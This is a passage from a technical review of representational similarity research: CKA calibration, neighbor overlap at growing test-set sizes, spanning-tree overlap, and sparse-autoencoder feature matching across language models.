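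The gap narrowed with better captions. On DOCCI and on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained specifically to match images with captions. Two representations can therefore match well enough to be useful even if their score is far below one. However, all of these scores come from 1,024 inputs, and neighbor overlap falls on larger test sets if k stays at ten.

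## Whether the calibration itself removed the trend

Calibration removed much of CKA's trend with model size but hardly any of the trend in neighbor overlap, so Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local neighborhoods converge. Shi and colleagues object that the calibration could have produced this contrast by itself. It subtracts the chance level of the whole search over layers, and that level can rise with model size even if the chance level of the best-matching layers stays low at every size.

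### A threshold set by other layers

The chance baseline of CKA depends on the effective dimensions of the two layers being compared, so it differs between pairs of layers. On 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 51 have a baseline of 0.05, and two with an effective dimension of 184 have a baseline of 0.18. Chance scores typically stay within a few thousandths of these baselines. When a researcher shuffles the inputs and takes the highest score over all pairs, that score almost always comes from the pair with the largest baseline, so the threshold is just above that baseline. The highest score on the unshuffled inputs may come from a different pair.

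Suppose that we compare a vision model with a small language model and then with a larger one:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer maximum | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Calibrated score | 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 | 0.16/0.82 = 0.20 |

The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls. This happens whenever the larger model's threshold is above about 0.15.

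Whether the fall is an artifact depends on the baseline of the layers that gave the maximum. By the earlier approximation, a score is close to b + (1 − b)c for a baseline b and a true similarity c. If the baseline of these layers is 0.05 for both models, their true similarity rises from 0.26 to 0.31, and calibration has reversed a real trend. If the maximum instead comes from the layers with the largest baseline, their true similarity falls from 0.22 to 0.20, and the fall is real. The raw maxima and thresholds are the same in both cases.

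Shi and colleagues turn the reversal into a theorem. Let T₁ and T₂ be the layer maxima of two pairs of models, B₁ and B₂ their largest chance baselines, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ the most by which each threshold can differ from its baseline. For a score whose highest possible value is one:

- If B₁ = B₂ and T₂ exceeds T₁ by more than ζ₁ + ζ₂, calibration does not reverse their order, though both scores may become zero.
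- If T₂ is larger than T₁, T₁ is above B₁ + ζ₁, and (1 − T₁)(1 − B₂ + ζ₂) < (1 − T₂)(1 − B₁ − ζ₁), calibration reverses their order.

The second condition is easier to understand if we write the calibrated score as 1 − (1 − T)/(1 − τ), where T is the raw score and τ is the threshold. The larger model loses its lead if, from the smaller model to the larger, 1 − τ shrinks by a larger proportion than 1 − T. In the example, with baselines of 0.10 and 0.18, the reversal is certain if each threshold is within about 0.014 of its baseline.

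The same proof works for a single pair of layers chosen in advance, but then the baseline is the one for the layers being compared, so subtracting it is appropriate.

Neighbor overlap and debiased CKA avoid the problem because their baselines are the same for every pair of layers and every pair of models. Calibration then subtracts nearly the same amount from every score, so it can change the order of two models only if their scores were almost equal before calibration.

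### Four families of language models

To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues compared four families of language models with the 17 vision models from the original reanalysis. They used the same 1,024 captioned images and 500 shuffles. For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between the maximum CKA over layers and language model size, and averaged these correlations over the vision models. The last column below gives the lowest possible one-sided p-value for each family, which depends only on how many model sizes the family has.

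| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 (0.56 to 7.1 billion) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.008 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 (7 to 30 billion) | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.17 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 (3 to 13 billion) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Pythia | 7 (70 million to 6.9 billion) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.0002 |

Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend along LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA would arise by chance one time in six. Using 17 vision models doesn't solve this, because all of them are compared with the same three language models. Size, depth and width also increase together within these families, so we can't separate their effects using this data.

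In the three families that lost or reversed their trend, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. In the Pythia family, the raw score rose by 0.024 each time model size doubled, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. Both patterns agree with the theorem.

Shi and colleagues had the BLOOMZ result before they derived the theorem, so that result doesn't test the theorem. For the other three families, they recorded their predictions before computing any score that involved the new models. They forecast the thresholds from the effective dimension of each layer, which they measured from one model at a time.

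These forecasts were accurate, with a median gap of 0.0018 between the threshold and the predicted largest baseline on LLaMA-1. The forecasts and the raw scores together were also enough to predict which of two models would rank higher after calibration in 30 of the 34 comparisons involving the largest OpenLLaMA model and in 352 of the 357 Pythia comparisons. All 382 predictions were correct.

This is strong evidence that the threshold follows the largest baseline. It is weaker evidence that the lost trends are artifacts, because the order after calibration can be calculated directly from the raw scores and thresholds.

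The only confirmatory test of whether calibration removes the trend used Pythia, the model family with the most sizes. The team predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.03 (p = 0.32). Calibrated CKA therefore still increases with size in this family, even by the original method. Some of the increase may come from the smallest models, which are very weak.

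The other failure concerns LLaMA-1. The team also calibrated each pair of layers against its own shuffles before taking the maximum, and predicted that the trend would stay positive, but it fell from 0.68 to −0.88. Because each pair had its own threshold, a threshold set by other layers can't explain the reversal. The layers with the highest raw scores probably had rising baselines of their own. On OpenLLaMA, too, the two ways of calibrating gave almost the same trend, 0.21 and 0.18. The mismatch in the worked example is possible in principle, but it seems to have had little effect in these two families.

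As the theorem predicts, calibration changed the trends for neighbor overlap and debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in every family. The debiased CKA result conflicts with the original study, in which the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. When Shi and colleagues pooled the families, they got a correlation of 0.37 before calibration and 0.36 after. A coding difference is unlikely to explain the conflict, since they checked that their version of the score matches the original code.

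The conclusion about ordinary CKA also changed as they added models to the pooled data. The pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported was absent with eight language models, partly present with ten, and undecidable with eleven, according to a rule fixed in advance.

### Layers chosen in advance

A researcher who chooses the layers beforehand doesn't need to correct for a search. Shi and colleagues fixed two depths in advance, the middle of each network and its last layer. With Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, calibration left the sign of the CKA trend unchanged at both depths in all four families. On LLaMA-1, where the calibrated maximum had a trend of −0.85, the trends at the two fixed depths were 0.97 and 1.00.

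On BLOOMZ, the team subtracted the mean of the shuffled scores instead of the threshold, and the trend was 0.70 at mid depth (p = 0.12) and 0.92 at the last layer (p = 0.02). Reducing every model to its 128 leading principal components changed these trends by 0.00 and −0.07, so differences in width don't explain them. The preregistered rule for this test returned the label "genuine global loss", which the team calls false as worded because the trend remained.

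The evidence from OpenLLaMA is less convincing. Its calibrated trend at the last layer was 0.56, but about 70% of the vision models were no more similar to the 7-billion-parameter model than to the 3-billion-parameter one. The positive trend depends on the 13-billion-parameter model.

The fixed-layer results are the best evidence that global similarity may still grow with size. They don't rule out the opposite result at other layers, and the middle layer of a small model may not correspond to the middle layer of a large one.

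### A trend that depends on clipping

The trends at fixed layers also depend on the clipping of large activations in Huh and colleagues' procedure. Each model has a single cut-off, computed by taking the 95th percentile of each input's absolute activations over all layers and averaging these percentiles over the inputs.

Shi and colleagues repeated the BLOOMZ comparison without clipping, but still scaled each row to length one. The table shows the results at mid depth, after subtracting the mean of the shuffled scores:

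| | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, size trend | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| CKA, range of average scores | 0.113 to 0.130 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| Neighbor overlap, size trend | 0.84 | −0.92 |
| Neighbor overlap, range of average scores | 0.034 to 0.041 | 0.018 to 0.024 |

Without clipping, CKA fell with each increase in model size for all 17 vision models. Very large activations are a likely reason. If a few of them dominate a language model's middle layers, CKA mostly compares the vision model with those few features, which would explain why the scores are about a tenth as high.

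The trend in neighbor overlap also reversed, so this is a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis as well as the Platonic one. At this depth, larger BLOOMZ models are more or less similar to vision models depending on whether the researcher clips the activations first. Clipping is a reasonable choice, but a claim about convergence should hold over a range of cut-offs. The p-values for these four trends are between 0.017 and 0.12, uncorrected for multiple testing.

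### What the calibration guarantees

The best defense of the original calibration is that it controls false positives for the number Gröger and colleagues report, which is a maximum over layers. In the worked example, the larger model's largest baseline was about 0.18. Even if that model had nothing in common with the vision model, its maximum over layers would be about 0.18 in almost every sample. A researcher who set the threshold at 0.05, the baseline of the best-matching layers, would then call the two models similar nearly every time. To keep false positives at 5%, the threshold has to be near the largest baseline.

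Calibrating the maximum reduces sensitivity. For example, two layers with a baseline of 0.05 and a true similarity of 0.10 would score about 0.15, and the calibrated maximum would not detect their similarity.

The guarantee covers any summary of the layer scores, as long as the researcher recomputes the same summary on the shuffled data. It would therefore also cover subtracting each pair's chance baseline from its score, taking the maximum of the adjusted scores, and calibrating that maximum. This would control false positives without letting a high-dimensional pair of layers set the threshold for all the others.

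However, the guarantee applies only to unrelated models, and all 204 pairs in the original reanalysis were significantly similar. The threshold objection doesn't weaken that finding. But when every pair is related, controlling false positives doesn't ensure that a calibrated score of 0.22 reflects more shared structure than one of 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues also present the calibrated score as an effect size, a measure of how far similarity exceeds chance. This works well for a single pair of layers. Under the same approximation as before, the calibrated score after a search over layers is only a lower bound on the true similarity of the layers that gave the maximum. If the bound is close for small models and loose for large ones, the calibrated score can fall while the true similarity rises.

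To find out whether similarity grows with model size, a researcher has to test the trend itself. One way is to reassign the sizes among the models in every possible order and count how often the resulting trend is at least as strong as the real one. Shi and colleagues obtained their p-values for BLOOMZ this way. More images or shuffles can't make up for having only three sizes.

### A global component shared by vision encoders

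*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) applied the same calibration to other models and found global similarity that remained afterward. The main panel has 14 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Twelve of them, including ResNet-50 and DINOv2, are in a group the paper calls discriminative. The other two learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. On 13,394 images, calibrated CKA separated the two groups by a factor of 7.4, and a version based on nearest neighbors by a factor of about five.

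The threshold objection doesn't apply to Radwan, who used only each network's penultimate layer and so had no maximum over layers to calibrate. But with so many images, the calibration had little to correct. Two layers with an effective dimension of 100 would have a chance baseline of only 0.007. The calibration therefore rules out a small-sample artifact, but the similarity could still come from the images themselves. The reconstruction networks were given the same images and scored much lower, which suggests that the images alone don't explain the high scores.

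For the paper's headline result, Radwan combined the features of five encoders and found the 16 directions along which the features varied most, separately for natural photographs, medical scans, satellite images and microscope images. The directions from different kinds of image had a median similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.26 for raw pixels. The same five encoders supplied the features every time, so the result shows that their leading directions are similar across kinds of image, but doesn't compare one encoder with another.

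Radwan also compared six language models from five families. The median calibrated score was 0.91, and all 15 pairs had the lowest p-value possible with 200 shuffles. A comparison of vision with audio failed the test.

These results agree with Gröger and colleagues' finding that CKA between trained models is usually above chance. The vision comparison is between kinds of training, so it can't show whether global similarity increases with model size.

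## Neighbor overlap as the number of test inputs grows

Calibration left the trend in neighbor overlap with model size almost unchanged. But most of that evidence uses the ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 captioned images, and how near those neighbors are depends on the number of images.

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, an input's neighbors are the closest 1% of the other inputs. With a million inputs, they are the closest 0.001%. The test with 1,024 inputs is fairly coarse. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so in a balanced sample, the closest 1% of images could fill ten whole classes. Two models could then share every neighbor even if they agreed only on which ten classes were closest to each image.

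For a fixed k, neighbor overlap is a much stricter test of similarity when the test set is larger. Suppose the input is a photograph of a car with its caption. In a small set, its nearest neighbor in both models may be the only other car, because nothing else comes close. In a large set, its nearest neighbor in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbor in the language model is a caption that names the same make of car, so the two don't match even though both are reasonable.

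### From 1,024 inputs to 15 million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by keeping the original 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries and enlarging the pool of possible neighbors for each model, first to a million pairs from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web. They removed near-duplicates because these would have given both models easy matches.

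For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the smallest pool to 0.008 in the largest. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When k was set to 1% of the pool, the overlap was about the same at every pool size.

An overlap of 0.008 means that the models share one neighbor for about every 12 queries. By chance, they would share one for every 150,000, so the agreement is still far from random. However, most of the matches Koepke and colleagues inspected in the larger pools were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. They also argue that an overlap many times higher than chance isn't evidence of convergence, because identical representations would share all their neighbors at any pool size.

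A larger pool doesn't automatically reduce overlap. At k = 1, the overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at every pool size, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Overlap was lower between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently. But none of these same-modality pairs lost more than about half of its overlap, whereas the overlap between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold.

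Koepke and colleagues also checked several other explanations. The overlap still fell when they chose the best pair of layers again at each pool size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. Captions of about 500 words, which a Gemini model wrote for the million Wikipedia images, raised the overlap but didn't stop it from falling. The overlap of text with video and with audio followed the same pattern in pools of up to 100,000.

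The trend with language model strength also depends on the scale. In the pool of 1,024, stronger language models clearly shared more neighbors with DINOv2. In the pool of a million, this trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000, again 1% of the pool. The disappearance is weaker evidence than the return, because differences between models must shrink when all their scores are close to zero.

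### Newer language models

In a separate test, Koepke and colleagues returned to the original 1,024 pairs to see whether the trend had continued. They measured the overlap between DINOv2 and 55 language models, from the BLOOMZ family to recent releases. They fitted a line relating overlap to benchmark scores for the models Huh and colleagues had used, then checked how well it predicted the overlap of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original set, on at least one benchmark.

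On four tests of reasoning and knowledge (ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2), the predictions had an R² between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative R² means the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. The newer models' overlap had leveled off. Leaving out models with extra training for instructions or reasoning made the fit worse. The same plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

On HellaSwag and Wikitext, two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the old line still had some predictive value (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). But recent models score near the top of the scale on these benchmarks, which makes them hard to compare.

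The plateau may be due more to the captions than to the models. Koepke and colleagues found that the original Wikipedia captions lowered agreement even between two language models, and that more detailed captions raised the similarity between vision and language. Herbst and colleagues had found a stronger correlation with MMLU on detailed captions than on the Wikipedia ones. A better language model can't recover visual details that a caption leaves out, so its overlap with a vision model might stop rising on these 1,024 pairs while still rising on others. The vision model could also limit the overlap, because the test didn't scale both models together.

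### Several captions for one image

The original test also pairs each image with exactly one caption. But many captions can fit the same image, and many images can fit the same caption. To study this, Koepke and colleagues used CycleReward, a data set with 11 generated captions for each real image in one part and 12 generated images for each text prompt in the other. They added the extra captions one at a time while keeping the images fixed, or the extra images one at a time while keeping the prompts fixed.

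Overlap fell at k = 1, at k = 10 and even when k was 1% of the pool. It fell although the researchers counted two neighbors as a match whenever they came from the same original pair, including when they were different versions.

If a prompt has 12 images, the nearest neighbors of one of them are probably the other 11. The language model has only one copy of the prompt, so the prompt's nearest neighbors must be other prompts. Adding images therefore lowers the overlap even though neither model has changed.

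A modified score avoids this problem. For each query, the researchers fixed a radius in each model at the distance from the query to its k-th nearest other query. They then divided the number of items within both radii by the number within either, counting all versions of the same original as one item. This score stayed stable as they added captions or images. They conclude that the fall in this experiment is a limitation of neighbor overlap and doesn't show that the models disagree.

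### Counting inputs that cross the boundary

Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the fall in the larger pools comes from comparing the models at a finer scale. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take one input and draw a boundary around it that encloses its k nearest neighbors in the first model.
2. Look at the same inputs in the second model. Some of those neighbors are now too far away to make the list. The second list also has k places, so an equal number of inputs from outside the boundary must replace them.
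3. The overlap for this input is one minus the share of neighbors replaced.
4. An input crosses the boundary only if the models disagree enough about its distance. The number of replacements therefore depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary and how much the models disagree there.
5. Adding inputs while keeping k fixed pulls the boundary inward, so the overlap now depends on how well the models agree at shorter distances.
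6. Raising k in proportion to n keeps the boundary in about the same place, so the overlap should be stable.

Their theorem bounds the expected number of replaced neighbors. For any cut-off distance in the second model, the number replaced always lies between the number of the first model's neighbors that fall beyond the cut-off and the number of other inputs that fall within it. If the inputs are independent, some cut-off gives both counts the same expected value, κ, and the expected number of replacements is within √(κ/2) of κ. For example, with k = 100 and κ = 80, the average number of neighbors replaced is between about 74 and 86.

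Whether overlap rises or falls depends on how the disagreement changes as the boundary moves inward. Shi and colleagues conjecture three outcomes for a fixed k. If the disagreement shrinks faster than the distances, overlap approaches one. If the two shrink in proportion, overlap levels off between zero and one. If the disagreement hardly shrinks, overlap goes to zero, because the second model separates inputs that the first places very close together.

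A query's nearest neighbors get closer slowly as the pool grows. In measurements by Koepke and colleagues, increasing the pool from 1,024 to a million inputs raised the average cosine similarity between a query and its ten nearest neighbors from 0.717 to 0.888 in DINOv2 and from 0.400 to 0.701 in OpenLLaMA. For vectors of length one, this puts the neighbors only about a third closer, even though they make up a share of the pool about a thousand times smaller.

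### Measurements from 256 to 16,384 images

Shi and colleagues tested the argument on captioned images from COCO. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so the kind of data stayed the same as n grew. They summarized each pair of models by the slope of log overlap against log n. At k = 10, the median slopes were:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Slope | Overlap left after a tenfold increase in n |
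|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-410M models with different random seeds | 4 | −0.01 | 98% |
| Two vision models | 10 | −0.21 | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | 15 | −0.57 | 27% |
| Chance | | −1.00 | 10% |

The median neighbor overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times chance.

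At the same k/n, the scores were nearly independent of n. The medians for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10, but the medians for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. The team then replaced the language models with sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. They had recorded a prediction in advance that overlap would stay stable at a fixed k/n, and it did for k = 10 and k = 100.

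The crossing argument explains the direction of these changes better than their size. Predicting overlap on a larger set requires an estimate of how much two models disagree at short distances. None of the estimators the team tried passed the preliminary checks, so the team did not run the main planned test of the theory. In an informal comparison, the best estimator predicted a slope of −0.24 for vision and language models, less than half as steep as the observed −0.57.

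Overlap also depends heavily on the layer. These measurements used the middle layers of the vision models. Using the last layer instead raised the median overlap with language models on 1,024 images from 0.043 to 0.144, so a low score on a large test set may partly reflect a poor choice of layer. Overlap with the last layer still fell as n grew, with a slope of −0.42.

### Where the two readings differ

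The two teams agree on most of the facts. Both find that, for vision and language models, overlap at a fixed number of neighbors k falls as the number of test inputs n grows, but is roughly stable at a fixed k/n. Both also treat the original result, which used ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, as a measurement at a k/n of about 1%.

Koepke and colleagues take the fall in neighbor overlap as evidence that vision and language models share only coarse structure, and argue that convergence to a single representation would require agreement on fine detail as well. Shi and colleagues see the comparisons on 1,024 inputs and on a million as tests at different scales. On this view, the same pair of models can pass one and fail the other, so the result on a million inputs doesn't refute the result on 1,024.

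These readings are compatible. The same-modality pairs went through the same change of scale and kept most of their overlap. A finer scale lowers the score only when the models disagree at that scale, so the lower score between vision and language models is evidence that they disagree about close neighbors. It isn't evidence against the agreement that Huh and colleagues measured at the 1% scale.

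The COCO results complicate the contrast between modalities. Most of the same-modality comparisons by Koepke and colleagues were between two sizes of the same model, whose representations should be unusually similar. But overlap also fell across the ten pairs of different vision models on COCO. Vision models therefore often differ from each other in fine detail too, though less than they differ from language models.

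### What the shared coarse structure looks like

Koepke and colleagues also examined what the models share, using ImageNet photographs and generated captions. They computed RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, keeping only the few directions along which each representation varies most. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all directions. The remaining directions contained more than noise, because adding them steadily brought the distances within each model closer to those computed from its full representation. For pairs of models within one modality, RSA hardly fell as directions were added.

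Other results from the same experiment are harder to reconcile with the idea that vision and language models share coarse structure but not fine structure. Over all images, the RSA score between vision and language models was only 51 to 58% of the score between two vision models. It was 77 to 85% within single ImageNet classes, where the differences are finest, and about 84% for class averages, the coarsest comparison. The relative score was therefore about as high within classes as between class averages, yet Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest for the finest structure.

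A different kind of experiment supports the claim that the shared structure is real but coarse. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried to match images with captions without any known pairs. Their method groups each model's vectors into clusters, finds the pairing of clusters with the highest CKA, then refines a rotation that maps one model's vectors onto the other's.

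On COCO, averaged over 21 pairs of models, about 15% of the candidates were closer to an item than its true partner was. Random matching would give 50%, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, gives 0.06%. The recovered map put 47% of CIFAR-10 images in the correct class out of ten.

The matching method makes errors of its own, so the 15% doesn't directly measure how much fine structure the models share. Shi and colleagues point to a test by the same team in which one speech encoder processed two people reading the same sentences. The two sets of vectors already matched perfectly without any rotation, but the method still left about 27% of candidates closer than the true partner.

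### Shared relations and shared distances

You et al. used the minimum spanning tree as a global counterpart to neighbor overlap. The tree covers all the inputs but records only which are linked.

The tree-building procedure starts with every input separate and goes through the possible links from shortest to longest, adding a link only if it joins two groups that are still unconnected. A tree for n inputs always has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

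You et al. call tree overlap a global measure because the tree has to connect all the inputs. If the inputs form two distant clusters, all of an input's nearest neighbors may lie in its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters. Tree overlap was significant for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap across the pairs was 0.968.

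They then required the models to also agree on the length of each shared link. With a loose tolerance of 1, neighbor overlap kept 86% of its average calibrated score and tree overlap kept 83%. At 0.1, they kept 39% and 35%, and at 0.01 only about 6% each. The two measures differed clearly only at stricter tolerances. At 0.001, all the pairs still had significant neighbor overlap, but only 85% had significant tree overlap. At 0.0001, the figures were 90% and 40%. You and colleagues conclude that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the distinction between local and global structure.

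This comparison requires tree overlap to measure something different from neighbor overlap, but the two mostly measure the same thing. About 88% of the shared links that Shi and colleagues counted join an input to its nearest neighbor, so one would expect the two scores to have a correlation as high as 0.968.

The 88% mainly reflects how spanning trees are built. Nearest-neighbor links make up 84 to 85% of each language model's tree, so a random selection of the tree's links would give nearly the same figure. Only the remaining 15% or so could show global agreement. With 2,047 inputs, each tree has about 300 such links, and a vision model and a language model shared only about five of them at the middle layers and eleven at the last layer. These counts are well above chance, but they are a small basis for a claim about global convergence.

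It is still unclear whether the number of these shared links grows with model size. Across the BLOOMZ family, the trend was −0.16 at the middle layers and 0.57 at the last layer, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

Tree overlap should also fall as the test set grows, because most of a tree's links join nearest neighbors. An input's nearest neighbor is the closest 0.1% of the other inputs in a test set of 1,024, but the closest 0.0001% in a test set of a million.

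### What a small test set inflates

A small sample can give unrelated layers a high CCA or ordinary CKA score, but it barely inflates neighbor overlap. On 1,024 inputs, correcting for chance lowers the overlap score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA only from 0.135 to about 0.126.

A small test set makes two representations seem to agree on finer details than they do. Among 1,024 inputs, they may need to agree on little more than broad categories to share some of an input's ten nearest neighbors. Neither calibration nor a permutation test can reveal this, because both compare the score with chance at the same number of neighbors k and inputs n.

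## Interpretable features compared across language models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it stands for a single concept, such as a month or an emotion.

Features matter for safety because researchers can use them to monitor a model or change its behavior, for example by strengthening a feature linked to refusing harmful requests. Teams currently find and label features separately for every model. If the same features existed in other models, much of that work would carry over. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) suggest building interpretability tools on a model with 2 billion parameters and using them unchanged on one with 9 billion. Their evidence is SVCCA and RSA scores.

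### From matched features to a score

The method comes from Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They compared models that split text into the same tokens:

1. Run the same web text through both models and record every feature's activation on every token. The Pythia models got 30,000 tokens and the Gemma models 22,500.
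2. Pair each feature in the first model with the feature in the second whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Drop pairs that respond strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1. Keep only one-to-one pairs.
4. Put the features' decoder vectors (their directions in each model's activation space) into two tables, with paired features in matching rows. Compute SVCCA and RSA between the tables.
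5. Pair the features at random and compute the scores again, usually 100 times.

| Models | Width | Features per autoencoder | Pairs left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 512 and 768 | 32,768 | 1,880 to 7,553 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 2,048 and 2,304 | 16,384 | 1,266 to 4,650 |

Middle layers scored highest, and nearly every pair of layers after the first scored significantly higher than the random pairings at the 1% level. A revised version of the paper added larger models. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195, while random pairings averaged 0.009 and 0.0004. Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B had an SVCCA of only 0.30 at layer 25, after the filters removed 93% of the pairs.

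Son and colleagues applied much the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA reached 0.73 and RSA reached 0.22. Random pairings had an average SVCCA between 0.005 and 0.034.

### When features are the sample

Each row of a table here is a feature, rather than an input as in the earlier comparisons, so n is the number of feature pairs left after filtering. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily raise n. In every comparison with layer 17 of Gemma-1-2B, fewer than 1,900 pairs remained, which is below the width of either model.

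The problem is worse for single concepts. Lan and colleagues also ran comparisons using only the features that respond to words from one category, such as emotions. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, that left 24 features, each a row in tables with 512 and 768 columns. Ordinary CCA would give any pairing of those rows a perfect score. SVCCA's usual 99% cut-off would barely help, because 24 vectors that point in different directions need nearly all of the 23 dimensions left after centering.

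But the random pairings scored far below one:

| Concept | Features | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairing | Expected for one direction | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

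The fifth column is √(2/(π(n − 1))), the average absolute correlation between two unrelated variables measured on n features. The random scores are very close to these values, so the SVCCA calculation probably kept only one direction from each table.

If the SVCCA scores use only one leading direction from each model, they avoid CCA's failure on wide tables but describe much less than the whole feature space. An SVCCA of 0.70 would then mean that the features line up similarly along that direction in each model. RSA uses distances in all directions, which may be why it is so much lower. A score based on one direction can also change abruptly when two directions have similar variance and swap places. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

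Small subsets also make the scores imprecise. With 24 independent features, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.92. With 31 features, a correlation of 0.50 has an interval of about 0.18 to 0.73. The intervals overlap, so these data can't show that emotions are more alike across models than people and roles.

The 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m aren't independent either. They respond to only 13 different keywords, with four features responding to "free" and another four to "pain". Features that share a keyword probably have similar decoder vectors, so they add less information than the same number of independent features would. Shuffling each feature separately will make the random scores vary too little.

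### How matching raises the result

Choosing the best of thousands of candidates directly raises the activation correlation. Sparse features make this worse. The main Pythia-70m autoencoders activate 16 of their 32,768 features per token, so an average feature is active on about 15 of the 30,000 tokens.

Suppose that two unrelated models have 32,768 features each, and that every feature is equally active on 15 random tokens. For any feature in one model, there is about a 55% chance that some feature in the other shares at least two of its tokens, which gives a correlation of at least 0.13. More than half of the features would therefore pass the 0.1 cut-off by chance. If every feature were active on only five tokens, a single shared token would give a correlation of 0.20, and nearly every feature would have such a match.

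The effect on SVCCA and RSA is less direct because features are matched by their activations but scored on their decoder vectors, so an accidental match has no obvious way to raise the score. This makes the design less circular than using the same data for both steps. Layers with highly correlated activations can still have low scores. In the comparison by Son and colleagues, the mean activation correlation was highest between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one, yet layer 39 had low SVCCA scores, averaging 0.374.

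Matching can still raise the decoder scores by sorting features into broad groups. Suppose some features in each model respond to fragments of words and the rest to whole phrases, and this division accounts for 70% of the variance along each model's leading decoder direction. Matching by activation would mostly pair fragment features with fragment features, even if no individual feature had a counterpart in the other model. If the pairing within each group were random, the leading directions would still have a correlation of 0.70.

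Random pairing mixes the groups, so its score would be close to zero and the p-value would be tiny. The test would correctly detect that the models share a broad division, but it would be wrong to conclude that they share individual features. Random pairing is therefore too easy a baseline. The real score is computed after a search for the best partners, which the baseline omits.

Groups like these exist within a single model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. The features that rarely reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, while those that consistently reappeared responded more often to phrases and broader meanings. A simple classifier could partly separate the two kinds using their decoder vectors, and it worked about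 as well on an autoencoder trained with a different seed.

The filters also raise the scores. For two autoencoders trained on the same small story-writing model, removing features that respond to periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features that respond to seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the gain doesn't come just from having fewer rows. But the 0.94 covers only the features that remained, and in the comparisons between models the filters usually removed 70 to 90% of the pairs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) divides the number of matches by the size of the whole dictionary, which is a safer denominator because it includes inactive and unmatched features.

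### What the controls covered

Lan and colleagues ran one control that repeats the matching and filtering. They trained autoencoders on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights everywhere except in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and compared them with autoencoders for the trained model. SVCCA and RSA scores were both very low, which is good evidence that the procedure doesn't produce high scores automatically.

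However, only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters, and the autoencoders in this test were weak. They were trained on 100 million tokens, versus 8.2 billion for the main Pythia-70m autoencoders. SVCCA between corresponding layers averaged only 0.376 even when the two autoencoders came from the same trained model and differed only in their seed.

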